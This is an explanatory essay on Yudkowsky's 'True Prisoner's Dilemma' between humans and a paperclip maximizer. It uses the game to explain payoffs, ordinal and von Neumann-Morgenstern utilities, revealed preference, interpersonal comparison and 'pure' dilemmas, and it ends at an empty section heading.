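# Payoffs, utilities and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma between agents with different values

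## The Prisoner's Dilemma played for lives and paperclips

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to "cooperate" or "defect". Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and since the 1950s the Prisoner's Dilemma has been its standard simple model of how cooperation fails.

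The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't require both players to want the same sort of thing, as they do in the usual story, where each wants less time in prison. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, one player wants to save human lives, the other wants paperclips, and neither values what the other wants. People often say that mutual cooperation is better "overall", or that defecting hurts the other player more than it helps the defector. Such claims seem harmless when both players' payoffs are years in prison, but it is much less clear what they could mean when one player's payoffs are lives and the other's are paperclips.

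### Two prisoners, four outcomes

Police are holding two partners in crime in separate cells. Each must decide, without talking to the other or being able to reconsider, whether to testify against the other or stay silent. In Yudkowsky's version, each initially faces a one-year sentence. Testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two years to the partner's. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the partner, and testifying counts as defecting.

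| | B stays silent | B testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A: 1 year (R); B: 1 year (R) | A: 3 years (S); B: goes free (T) |
| **A testifies** | A: goes free (T); B: 3 years (S) | A: 2 years (P); B: 2 years (P) |

The letters T, R, P and S conventionally stand for a player's payoffs. T is the "temptation" of defecting alone, R the "reward" for mutual cooperation, P the "punishment" for mutual defection, and S what the "sucker" gets for cooperating alone. A payoff is the number a game assigns to a player for an outcome. Outcomes the player likes better get higher numbers, so here fewer years make a higher payoff. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when each player ranks T above R, R above P, and P above S. In the simplest form of the game, only this ranking matters, so the gaps between the numbers can be any size. Yudkowsky opens his post with an abstract version of the same dilemma,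 in which T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 2 and 0.

If B stays silent, A serves one year by staying silent and none by testifying. If B testifies, A serves three years by staying silent and two by testifying. Testifying is better for A in both cases, so game theorists say that defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating. A doesn't have to guess what B will do or even know what B wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires only that each player knows their own payoffs. The same reasoning applies to B, so both testify and serve two years each, when they could have served one each by staying silent.

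Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing their own move alone. Mutual silence isn't an equilibrium, because either prisoner could go free by defecting while the other stays silent. But both prisoners prefer mutual silence to mutual defection, so switching to it would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that is better for at least one agent and worse for none, judged by each agent's own preferences.

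The dominance argument and the Pareto argument compare different pairs of outcomes. Dominance holds the other player's move fixed and varies one's own. The Pareto improvement changes both moves, which neither prisoner can do alone. Both arguments are valid, which is why the problem has lasted.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering the game. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to find out whether people would settle on the Nash equilibrium of steady defection, and the two did not. John Nash commented on a draft of the report that the experiment left open what would be rational in a single play. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. He often gets the credit for the name as well, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it first appeared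 in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

The same entry gives a second example. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, but each likes the colour of the other's cap better. They would also both rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Keeping is better for each player whatever the other does, so both keep their caps, although both would have preferred to swap. The swap would benefit both players precisely because their tastes differ. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the players' preferences differ about as much as they can.

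### Substance S

Four billion people are dying of a disease that only substance S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its own universe. The maximizer can turn S into paperclips. Just before the connection between the universes collapses, each side gets one chance to seize some extra S for itself. Seizing it destroys part of it, and cooperating means not seizing it.

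| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives saved; 2 paperclips | 0 lives saved; 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives saved; 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved; 1 paperclip |

If the maximizer cooperates, the human side saves three billion people by defecting and two billion by cooperating. If the maximizer defects, the human side saves one billion by defecting and nobody by cooperating. Either way, defecting saves an extra billion people. Allan Crossman, commenting on the post, concluded that the human side is choosing between a billion lives and two paperclips. But the maximizer can argue the same way, since defecting always gets it one more paperclip. If both sides follow this reasoning and defect, a billion people live and the maximizer gets one paperclip. If both cooperated, two billion people would live and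 the maximizer would get two paperclips.

The payoffs have the same structure as in the prison story, where testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two to the partner's. Here, if the humans seize, they save a billion more people and the other side loses two paperclips. If the other side seizes, it gains one paperclip and two billion fewer people are saved. Subtracting each prison sentence from three gives Yudkowsky's table exactly. The payoffs would follow if there were four units of substance S, each enough to save a billion people or make one paperclip, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. With no seizures, each side gets two units. A side that seizes takes two units from the other and destroys one of them. This would also answer one of the post's readers, who asked why four billion people are ill when no outcome saves more than three billion.

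Several of the conditions block ways out of the dilemma. The maximizer cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans can't offer to make some in ours or threaten to destroy some. The two sides have never met and will never meet again, which removes reputation, revenge and later rounds as reasons to cooperate. One commenter nevertheless proposed putting a bomb on each side's pile and giving the detonator to the other side. That might well work, but only by changing the payoffs so that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

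### Why not two prisoners?

Yudkowsky calls the standard story "fake". Readers are supposed to imagine that they care only about themselves, and he thinks people can't do this on instruction, any more than jurors can forget how events turned out because a judge tells them to. Most people would mind sending a confederate to prison for three years. They may say they are playing for the shortest sentence, but they care about more than that, so the years in the table are not their real payoffs.

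This can change the game in more than one way. Suppose a prisoner has a sense of fairness and would rather both stay silent than walk free by testifying against a silent partner, but would still hate to be the only one who stayed silent. The prisoner now ranks R above T, but still ranks P above S. Defecting no longer dominates. The best move is to do whatever the partner does, mutual silence becomes a second equilibrium, and, as Yudkowsky notes, the main question is whether the partner sees it the same way. Or suppose a prisoner feels sympathy, and counts each year of the partner's sentence as a fraction *c* of a year of their own. Whatever the partner does, testifying takes one year off the prisoner's own sentence and adds two to the partner's, which the prisoner counts as 2*c* years. Once *c* is greater than one half, staying silent is the dominant move. In both cases the game is no longer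 a Prisoner's Dilemma, although the prosecutor's offer is the same.

So a reader who feels drawn to mutual silence may have solved an easier problem than the one stated. Yudkowsky uses paperclips to prevent this. Sympathy with the maximizer's goal would overturn the case for defection only if the human player valued a single paperclip in another universe at half a billion lives or more, and nobody does. Yudkowsky says he chose the figures to produce "a sense of indignation" that the maximizer should want to trade lives for paperclips at all. A reader who feels that indignation ranks T above R without having to pretend.

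A reader who cares nothing for paperclips might still feel for the maximizer, which would lose what it wanted and perhaps feel cheated. Yudkowsky therefore stipulates that it has no experiences, including pleasure in gaining paperclips, hurt at losing them or a sense of betrayal. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), he suspects, though he says he isn't sure, that sympathy is on by default in humans, who tend to hurt when they see others hurt. A paperclip maximizer has no sympathy. It picks whichever action leads to the greatest expected number of paperclips, and happiness plays no part in the choice. Since it has neither pleasure nor welfare, its payoffs can't be amounts of either, but it still has a definite ranking of the four outcomes.

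One commenter thought a ruthless human would have worked just as well, because people can picture a villain without empathy more easily than an empathic person with slightly different motives. The commenter may be right about that, but a villain suffers in prison like anyone else, and a reader who minds that even slightly still cares what happens to the other player, as in the original prisoners' story.

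The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the whole difficulty rests on a beginner's mistake. The entries in a payoff matrix are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player. He wrote that teachers say this repeatedly and students still misunderstand it. Yudkowsky replied that this was his point, because telling people that the payoffs are utilities (numbers that represent an agent's preferences) achieves little until they have an example in which the payoffs are close to their own utilities. Hanson granted that the example made the point clearer, but said he would still begin an introductory course with the prisoners, because they are simpler. Little disagreement remains, since payoffs are meant to include everything a player cares about, and years in prison are, for most people, a poor measure of that.

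The scenario also shows that the dilemma does not depend on selfishness. The human player is trying to save billions of strangers, yet the dilemma is just as sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states more generally that members of a group who rationally pursue their goals, whatever those goals are, may all achieve them less well than if they had not pursued them rationally.

Yudkowsky did not mean any of this as an argument for defecting. In a postscript to the book version of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, he says he doesn't think rational agents should always defect in a single play, if the other player will cooperate when it expects the same in return. In the comments on *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), a sequel in which the two sides play a hundred rounds, he says he would cooperate with the maximizer if it reasoned in a certain way. But he first wants readers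 to set aside the feeling that mutual cooperation is nice in itself. In his view, someone who sees that mutual cooperation is better for the humans than mutual defection, but not that defecting while the maximizer cooperates is better for them still, has missed what makes the problem hard.

### What the table leaves open

The table gives each player four numbers, which appear to be counts of people for one player and of paperclips for the other. But a count doesn't measure how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. For example, the human side may not consider saving three billion people three times as good as saving one billion. This doesn't affect the dominance argument, which uses only the order of each player's preferences. But a player who is unsure what the other will do, and wants to weigh the chances, needs to know more than the order. The usual measure is von Neumann-Morgenstern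 utility, which is derived from an agent's preferences between lotteries.

Comparing payoffs across the columns requires an exchange rate between human lives and paperclips, and the table doesn't contain one. Two commenters on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* disagreed about this rate. One described an "impartial observer" as somebody who values a billion human lives the same as one paperclip, and who would therefore recommend mutual cooperation here just as with the prisoners. The other answered that there is nothing impartial about an observer who will give up billions of lives for the sake of a process that feels nothing. Perhaps there is some neutral way to find the rate, or perhaps any rate merely reflects the values of whoever proposes it.

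How much this matters is also disputed. Michael Webster, another commenter, claimed that nobody can call the equilibrium worse than some other outcome without comparing the two players' utilities. As stated, that looks too strong, because the humans prefer two billion lives to one billion, the maximizer prefers two paperclips to one, and neither preference refers to the other player. But people who argue for cooperation often also say that it produces the largest total, that it is the fair division, or that each player gives up little so that the other may gain a lot. These claims may well need the comparison Webster had in mind.

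## What a payoff number stands for

Game theorists usually shorten each cell of a payoff table to a pair of numbers, so mutual cooperation between the humans and the paperclip maximizer becomes (2, 2). The humans' 2 could be a physical amount, two billion lives. It could be a rank, meaning only that the humans prefer this outcome to any outcome marked 1 or 0. Or it could be a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, which also reflects the gambles the humans would accept. Some arguments about the game switch from one of these meanings to another.

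### Amounts and ranks

Amounts of money alone don't show what a player wants. Bonanno (2015), in a textbook on game theory, takes an example from the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose whether to split or steal a prize of $100,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, she should steal, because stealing never leaves her with less money and may leave her with more. But if she likes an even split best, and would rather Steven took the money than nobody, splitting is better for her whatever he does.

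Bonanno calls the table of prizes a *game-frame*. It becomes a game only when we add each player's ranking of the outcomes, and he complains that even game theorists sometimes do this by assuming that players are selfish and greedy. Yudkowsky's table of lives and paperclips is a game-frame. He stipulates the maximizer's ranking and relies on his readers to supply the human one.

The simplest way to write a ranking in numbers is an *ordinal* utility function, in which only the order of the numbers matters. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats the Prisoner's Dilemma this way in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (2015). He uses payoffs from 1 to 4 and points out that replacing one player's 4 with 12, the other's with 12,468 and both 1s with -36 would not change the game.

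### From gambles to utilities

When chance is involved, a ranking of outcomes may not be enough to determine which option a player prefers. Suppose the two sides could toss a coin to decide which of them seizes the extra substance S while the other holds back. The humans would then have an even chance of saving three billion people or nobody, whereas mutual defection would save one billion for certain. The humans rank saving three billion above saving one billion, and one billion above none, but this ranking doesn't settle whether they prefer the coin toss or mutual defection.

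Von Neumann and Morgenstern construct the numbers from such preferences between gambles. They first assign numbers to the worst and best outcomes. For the humans, the worst outcome is that nobody lives and the best is that three billion do. Any two numbers will work as long as the best outcome gets the higher one. The numbers here are 0 and 1.73, for a reason explained below.

Next, suppose the humans must choose between saving one billion people for certain and a gamble that saves three billion with some probability and nobody otherwise. If the probability is close to 100%, they take the gamble. If it is close to zero, they take the certain billion. They are indifferent at some probability in between, say 58%. The utility of saving one billion is then 58% of the way from 0 to 1.73, which is about 1. Suppose they are also indifferent between saving two billion for certain and an 82% chance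 of saving three billion. The utility of saving two billion is then about 1.41. So the humans' utilities for saving 0, 1, 2 and 3 billion people are 0, 1, 1.41 and 1.73.

These are the square roots of the number of lives saved, in billions. They are only an illustration, since Yudkowsky doesn't specify how the humans feel about gambles. Humans who cared only about the average number of lives saved would have been indifferent at 33% and 67%, and their utilities would rise in equal steps. The humans in the example need better odds than that to risk losing everyone.

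These humans value saving one billion lives for certain as much as a 58% chance of saving three billion. The coin gives them only a 50% chance, so they prefer mutual defection. Humans who cared only about the average number of lives saved would choose the coin, which saves 1.5 billion on average, even though both kinds of human rank the four outcomes of the original game identically.

The same method works for gambles with other prizes. Suppose the humans can either save two billion for certain or toss a coin that saves one billion or three billion. Saving one billion is as good to them as a 58% chance of saving three billion, so the toss is as good as a 79% chance, the average of 58% and 100%. Saving two billion for certain is as good as an 82% chance, so they choose that. Averaging the utilities gives the same answer, because the average of 1 and 1.73 is 1.37, which is less than the 1.41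 for saving two billion. Choosing the highest average, or *expected*, utility is a quick way to convert every gamble into a chance of the best outcome and pick the highest chance.

The conversion works only if the agent's preferences meet four conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. In comparisons like those above, there must be a probability at which it is indifferent. And replacing one prize in a gamble with another that the agent likes equally well must not change how much it likes the gamble. Real people often violate this last condition, so for them the numbers are an idealization.

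A utility built this way may not measure how much the humans care about each outcome. Perhaps they ask for 58% because the first billion lives matter more to them than later ones. Or perhaps every life matters equally to them, but they think it wrong to gamble with a billion lives they could save for certain. Both attitudes lead to the same choices between gambles, and so to the same utilities.

### Each player's own zero and unit

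The endpoints of the scale, 0 and 1.73, are arbitrary. With endpoints of 0 and 100, the humans' four utilities would be 0, 58, 82 and 100, and the humans would make exactly the same choices. In general, an agent's choices stay the same under rescaling, which means multiplying all of its von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities by any positive number and adding any constant. This allows much less freedom than an ordinal utility function does. Squaring the humans' utilities, for example, would keep their order but misrepresent the gambles they accept.

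Rescaling an agent's utilities preserves the ratios between its gains. Saving the first billion people adds 1 to the humans' utility, and saving two billion more adds 0.73. On the scale from 0 to 100, these gains become 58 and 42, in the same ratio. But utilities of 1.73 and 1 don't imply that saving three billion people is 1.73 times as good as saving one billion, because adding 5 to every utility changes that ratio to about 1.12 without changing the humans' preferences.

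The same method gives the maximizer its own scale. It always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, so it is indifferent between one paperclip for certain and a one-third chance of three. This means its utility rises by the same amount with each paperclip. The letters in the following table stand for each player's own outcomes, from T for defecting alone to S for cooperating alone.

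| | Lives saved (billions) | Humans' utility | Humans' utility, 0 to 100 | Paperclips | Maximizer's utility, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 1.73 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| **R** | 2 | 1.41 | 82 | 2 | 67 |
| **P** | 1 | 1 | 58 | 1 | 33 |
| **S** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both scales running from 0 to 100, mutual cooperation gives the humans 82 and the maximizer 67. These numbers don't show that the humans benefit more, because the choice to give both scales the same endpoints was arbitrary. The humans' scale was constructed from gambles involving only human lives, and the maximizer's from gambles involving only paperclips. Multiplying the maximizer's utilities by a thousand would change none of its preferences, but it would make the maximizer appear to gain far more than the humans.

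Payoffs of (2, 2) don't mean that the two players do equally well, and a move from (1, 1) to (2, 2) doesn't mean that they gain equally. One commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* proposed counting a billion lives as one unit of utility for the humans and a paperclip as one unit for the maximizer, which turns the table into the classic dilemma. That is a legitimate choice of units, provided the humans judge gambles only by the average number of lives saved. But it doesn't make a human unit worth the same as a maximizer unit. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the units can be compared in some other way.

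### Concern for the other player

As Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky, payoffs are supposed to include any concern for the other player. This rule leaves room for empathy, though another commenter thought that economists who present the problem this way are defining empathy away. Empathy just has to go into the payoffs before anybody works out what the players should do. Citing it again as a reason to accept a lower payoff would count it twice.

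Suppose the humans in the paperclip game value each paperclip the maximizer gets as much as *k* billion human lives. Their payoff is then the number of lives saved, in billions, plus *k* times the number of paperclips.

| | Humans' payoff | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.4 | *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the humans defect** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both cooperate** | 2 + 2*k* | 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| **Both defect** | 1 + *k* | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
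| **Only the maximizer defects** | 3*k* | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If the maximizer cooperates, the humans do better by defecting when 3 is greater than 2 + 2*k*. If it defects, they do better by defecting when 1 + *k* is greater than 3*k*. Both conditions simplify to *k* being less than one half, the threshold of half a billion lives per paperclip mentioned earlier.

With *k* at 0.4, the humans care a great deal about paperclips and still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting gains them only 0.2 if the maximizer cooperates, while moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains them 1.4. With *k* at 0.6, cooperating is better for them whatever the maximizer does. The maximizer's preferences haven't changed, so it still does better by defecting. If the humans cooperate and it defects, nobody lives and it gets three paperclips. The humans would prefer even this to mutual defection, by 1.8 to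 1.6. This gives some idea of how much they would have to care about paperclips for the dilemma to disappear.

This calculation needs only the order of the humans' payoffs. If the humans were also cautious about gambles, their utilities might be the square roots of the numbers in the table, but the order and the threshold would stay the same. The value of *k* describes something the humans want, just as a collector might want stamps. It doesn't compare the two players' utilities, so a rate for adding the humans' payoffs to the maximizer's would have to come from somewhere else.

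Real sympathy may make a player value having behaved well, as well as adding a fraction of the other player's gains to their own payoff. The blog post *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009) suggests that a prisoner who feels compassion for an accomplice finds even being betrayed less bad, because they at least didn't inform on a friend. This raises the prisoner's payoff for cooperating when the accomplice defects.

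Another commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* worked backwards, taking payoffs of 5, 3 and 0 to include sympathy already and asking what the players would have to be getting for themselves. Suppose each player's payoff is two-thirds of their own gain plus one-third of the other's. For a lone defector to have a payoff of 5 and the victim a payoff of 0, the defector must gain 10 and the victim must lose 5. Partly sympathetic players can therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it takes higher stakes. If each player gave both players' gains equal weight, the dilemma could not arise, because both would rank the outcomes in the same way.

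It is less clear whether payoffs should also cover how an outcome comes about. Yudkowsky says that the humans prefer saving three billion people to saving two billion "leaving aside the actions that produced it". Someone might agree about the outcomes and still think it wrong to seize substance S from a party that has held back, even a party without feelings. Hausman's definition would count that objection, because he takes the preferences in a game to be "total subjective comparative evaluations", which include everything that matters to the player in comparing two outcomes. If the objection is strong enough, the person prefers mutual cooperation to seizing the substance and doesn't face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

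### Payoffs as choices

Some economists go further and hold that payoffs only record what players choose. On this *revealed preference* view, saying that the humans prefer one outcome to another means that they choose the first when both are available. The game theorist Ken Binmore uses this idea to argue that defection in a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma needs no further defence. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) calls the analysis of the game trivial and wonders why some scholars feel such a need to "deny the obvious".

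Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, sets out Binmore's argument in detail before criticizing it. In the paperclip game, the argument runs as follows. If the humans knew that the maximizer had cooperated, they would seize, so seizing gets the higher payoff in that case. They would also seize if they knew that it had defected, so seizing gets the higher payoff there too. Their choice therefore doesn't depend on what they know about what the maximizer did, and if they are consistent, they will also seize when they don't know. On this view, the payoff for seizing is higher only because they would seize, so it is a mistake to say that they seize because the payoff is higher. It also follows that if they don't seize, the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

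Binmore distinguishes modelling a game, which includes settling the payoffs, from analysing it, which means working out what the players will do given those payoffs. Lehtinen agrees that it is reasonable to demand that nobody change the payoffs halfway through. He also agrees that rational players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma will defect, but he denies that this is true by definition.

The choices people make in a game often don't reveal which of its outcomes they prefer. In an example of Lehtinen's, one player goes left or right, and a second player then picks one of the two outcomes on that side. The first player's favourite outcome, worth 3 to them, is on the right, but the second player would pick the other outcome there, worth 0 to the first player. On the left, the second player would pick an outcome worth 2 to the first player. So the first player goes left and gets 2. An observer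 who defined the first player's preferences by this choice would conclude that they prefer the outcome worth 2 to the outcome worth 3.

Hausman, as Lehtinen reports, describes a preference that no choice could reveal, even in principle. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and if he does, she accepts or refuses. Darcy would much rather she accepted, but he can't choose between being accepted and being refused, because that choice is hers. Similarly, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would rather the other cooperated, but no move lets a player choose that. People also have preferences about things that nobody chooses. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

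A defender of Binmore can reply that payoffs represent hypothetical choices. On this version, the humans prefer saving three billion people to saving two billion if they would choose three billion when offered a direct choice between the two. Lehtinen finds this acceptable as an account of payoffs and thinks it is probably what Binmore meant. But this version gives up the chief attraction of revealed preference, which was that it relied only on what can be observed. It also doesn't establish that the humans will defect. They would choose mutual cooperation if offered a direct choice between that and mutual defection, but no one thinks this settles what they should do in the game, where they choose between two actions without knowing what the maximizer will do.

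Getting from the hypothetical choices to defection requires a further principle about choosing under uncertainty, such as maximizing expected utility. Suppose the humans care only about the average number of lives saved, and the maximizer cooperates with probability *p*. Defecting then saves (2*p* + 1) billion people on average and cooperating saves 2*p* billion, so defecting is better by a billion whatever *p* is. But this assumes that *p* is the same whether the humans cooperate or defect. If they thought the maximizer more likely to cooperate when they did, the result could be different. Whether they may reason that way is a serious question about rational choice that defining "payoff" can't settle.

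Elsewhere, Binmore rejects a similar argument, which uses revealed preference to defend *backward induction* (solving a game by starting from its last move and working back to the first). He objects that anyone who can fill in the payoffs after seeing how people played can make any behaviour fit. Lehtinen fairly asks why the same objection doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore reports that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in one-shot experiments, and that their behaviour changes markedly as they gain experience. They might care about the other player at first and later stop caring, or they might follow a habit suited to repeated dealings until they notice that this game is different. If we infer payoffs from each choice, we can describe both possibilities but can't tell them apart.

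Yudkowsky prefers saving three billion people to saving two billion, yet says that he would cooperate with a maximizer that reasoned in a certain way. Cooperating wouldn't prove that he had never been in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because he would still save the third billion if somebody simply offered to let him. He and Binmore disagree about which action follows from the preferences in the table, so their dispute can't be a misunderstanding about what payoffs are, which is how Binmore has described such disputes.

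Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, gives another argument against inferring preferences from choices. He distinguishes *sympathy*, where another's suffering makes a person feel worse, from *commitment*, where a person acts on principle even if it leaves them worse off. In his best-known example, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. Read literally, these choices imply that the guest prefers nothing to an apple when there is one apple, but an apple to nothing when there are two. Sen also argued that two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma might both do better, by their own preferences, if both acted as though they liked mutual cooperation best. An observer would then infer preferences that neither player has.

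Binmore answers that the modeller should write sympathy and commitment into the payoffs. This works well for sympathy, as in the calculation with *k*. It can also work for commitment, if taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different outcomes. But the guest's choices alone can't show that politeness makes them different, so somebody has to ask about the guest's reasons. Similarly, a player who holds back on principle but still wants the outcome that seizing would bring makes the same choices as a player who doesn't want it.

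Hausman's view seems the most useful for the paperclip game. He agrees with Binmore that payoffs should include everything that matters to the player, which would cover commitments as well as sympathies. But he thinks preferences are states of mind that explain choices only together with beliefs. If the humans wrongly believed that seizing would destroy the whole supply, they would hold back, but that wouldn't show that they preferred saving fewer people. A preference also doesn't have to concern the welfare of whoever has it. The people deciding for humanity may have no friends among the sick and may lose sleep over seizing, but still prefer that three billion strangers live.

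### Utility without feelings

Something that feels nothing can still have utilities. In older economics and philosophy, "utility" often meant pleasure or satisfaction. Bonanno still suggests thinking of it as an "index of satisfaction", but only as an aid to memory, and he adds that an ordinal utility function doesn't measure anything. Game theorists apply their methods to organisms that can't think, artificial agents and even cancer cells, without assuming that the cells feel satisfaction.

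The maximizer's utilities summarize what it would do and don't imply that any outcome would please it. Its utility is higher for three paperclips than for two because it would bring about three if it could. Its utility rises by the same amount with each additional paperclip because it accepts any gamble that raises the average number of paperclips.

The objections to the revealed preference view don't depend on feelings, so they also apply to the maximizer, although the view is more tempting for an agent with no feelings behind its behaviour than for a human being. If the maximizer defects, it gets three paperclips when the humans cooperate and one when they don't. It prefers that they cooperate, but it can't choose that any more than Darcy can choose Elizabeth's answer. It might also miscalculate how much of substance S survives a seizure and so pick the action that yields fewer paperclips.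 Explaining that mistake requires distinguishing its goal from its estimate of how to reach it. A goal that combines with estimates to produce actions can play the same part in an explanation as what Hausman calls a "subjective" preference, even without the inner life that word may suggest.

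## Which claims about the game need a common scale

A player's preferences don't determine the zero or the unit of that player's utilities, so we can test a claim about the game by rescaling each player's utilities separately, multiplying them by any positive number and adding any constant. If the claim stays true under every such rescaling, it needs no common scale. Otherwise, it depends on how the humans' utilities compare with the maximizer's, and anyone who makes the claim has to explain where that comparison comes from.

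In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a book about repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, Axelrod (1984) writes that the players' payoffs "need not be comparable at all". In his example, a journalist gets inside stories from a bureaucrat and presents the bureaucrat's policy arguments favourably in return. Neither has to know how many stories one argument is worth. Axelrod compares a player's payoffs to temperatures, which can be measured in Fahrenheit or Centigrade. To extend his comparison, someone reading thermometers in two rooms, each marked in unknown units, can tell that both rooms have got warmer but not which has warmed more.

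### Claims that pass

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma between players with different payoffs. The subscripts r and c stand for the two players, Row and Column.

- T_r > R_r and P_r > S_r: Row does better by defecting, whatever Column does.
- T_c > R_c and P_c > S_c: Column does better by defecting, whatever Row does.
- R_r > P_r and R_c > P_c: both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

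Every inequality compares two payoffs of the same player, so, as the entry points out, ">" needs no "interpersonal" meaning. Doubling the maximizer's utilities, or adding a million to all of them, preserves the maximizer's inequalities and doesn't affect the humans'. The dominance argument therefore needs no common scale, and neither do the claims that mutual defection is the only equilibrium and that both players prefer mutual cooperation to it.

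Michael Webster, commenting on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, thought that calling the equilibrium "worse" required comparing the two players. He had also misread the table and taken mutual cooperation for the equilibrium. Another reader replied that the equilibrium is mutual defection and that mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement on it. That answers Webster if "worse" means worse for each player. If it means worse in total, he had a point about needing a comparison, though mutual defection has a lower total than mutual cooperation on any scale that counts both players' gains as good.

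Mutual gain also covers only the two players. Axelrod mentions businesses that collude, which is good for them and bad for everybody else.

A player can know another's preferences without comparing them with its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the dilemma in which only one player has a dominant move. Suppose the humans, like the fair-minded prisoner described earlier, want to match whatever the other side does. The maximizer does better by seizing whatever the humans do, and if they know this and expect it to act accordingly, they will seize too. Both sides then get an outcome they like less than mutual cooperation. To reason this way, the humans need to know how the maximizer ranks the outcomes, but not whether a paperclip matters as much to it as a life does to them.

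Dominance needs even less information than mutual gain does. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) considers changes to payoffs where each new payoff may depend only on the old payoff for the same player and outcome. Tewolde proves that only two kinds of change, alone or combined, preserve the equilibria of every game. One is to multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number, and the other is to add a constant to all of a player's payoffs for one particular move by the opponent.

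Adding a constant to a player's payoffs for one of the opponent's moves is more than a rescaling, and it can remove the mutual gain from cooperation. Suppose a seizure by the maximizer also saved two billion people. The humans would still save an extra billion people by seizing, whatever the maximizer did, so seizing would still be their dominant move. But mutual defection would now save three billion people and mutual cooperation only two billion, so the humans would prefer mutual defection. Mutual gain therefore depends on more of each player's preferences than dominance does, but it still doesn't require comparing one player's payoffs with the other's.

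### Could a lottery be better for both?

Both players might prefer some gamble to mutual cooperation, such as a lottery that decides which of them seizes while the other holds back. The order of the payoffs isn't enough to settle whether both would prefer it, because that depends on how much each could gain or lose. Each player's own von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are enough to settle it, without a common scale.

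Let *p* be the probability that Row defects alone, and 1 − *p* the probability that Column does. Including some chance of mutual defection wouldn't help, because both players like that less than mutual cooperation. Row prefers the lottery to mutual cooperation if *p*T_r + (1 − *p*)S_r is greater than R_r, which rearranges to

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (R_r − S_r) / (T_r − R_r).

The left side is the odds that Row will be the one to defect. The right side is what Row would lose by being exploited, divided by what it would gain by exploiting. The more Row has to lose, the better the odds it needs. By the same reasoning, Column prefers the lottery if

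*p* / (1 − *p*) < (T_c − R_c) / (R_c − S_c).

A lottery can satisfy both players only if the lowest odds Row would accept are below the highest odds Column would accept. So no lottery over the other outcomes is better for both than mutual cooperation exactly when

(T_r − R_r)(T_c − R_c) ≤ (R_r − S_r)(R_c − S_c).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a dilemma that meets this condition *pure*, and credits the idea to Kuhn and Moresi's *Pure and Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas* (1995). Purity passes the rescaling test. The condition contains only differences, so any constant added to a player's utilities cancels. Multiplying Row's utilities by some factor multiplies one bracket on each side by that factor, so the factor cancels too, and the same is true for Column.

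In the paperclip game, if both players care only about averages, each gains 1 by seizing alone and loses 2 by being the only one to hold back. The left side is 1 × 1 = 1 and the right side is 2 × 2 = 4, so the game is pure. Multiplying the maximizer's utilities by a thousand changes the two sides to 1,000 and 4,000, so the game is still pure. Each player would accept the lottery only if its own chance of being the one that seizes were more than two-thirds, which can't be true for both. The cautious humans described earlier would want more than an 82% chance. With them in the game, the two sides are about 0.32 and 2.83.

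Not every Prisoner's Dilemma is pure. If T, R, P and S are 5, 2, 1 and 0 for each player, the left side is 9 and the right side is 4. Tossing a coin to decide who defects would give each player 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. The players can also average more than 2 without sharing a coin. If each defects with a probability of 10%, independently of the other, each gets 2.08 on average, because being the lone defector gives a player 3 more than mutual cooperation does, and being the lone cooperator, which is just as likely, gives 2 less. In such a game, cooperating every time is not the best plan available to the two players.

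### One inequality, two readings

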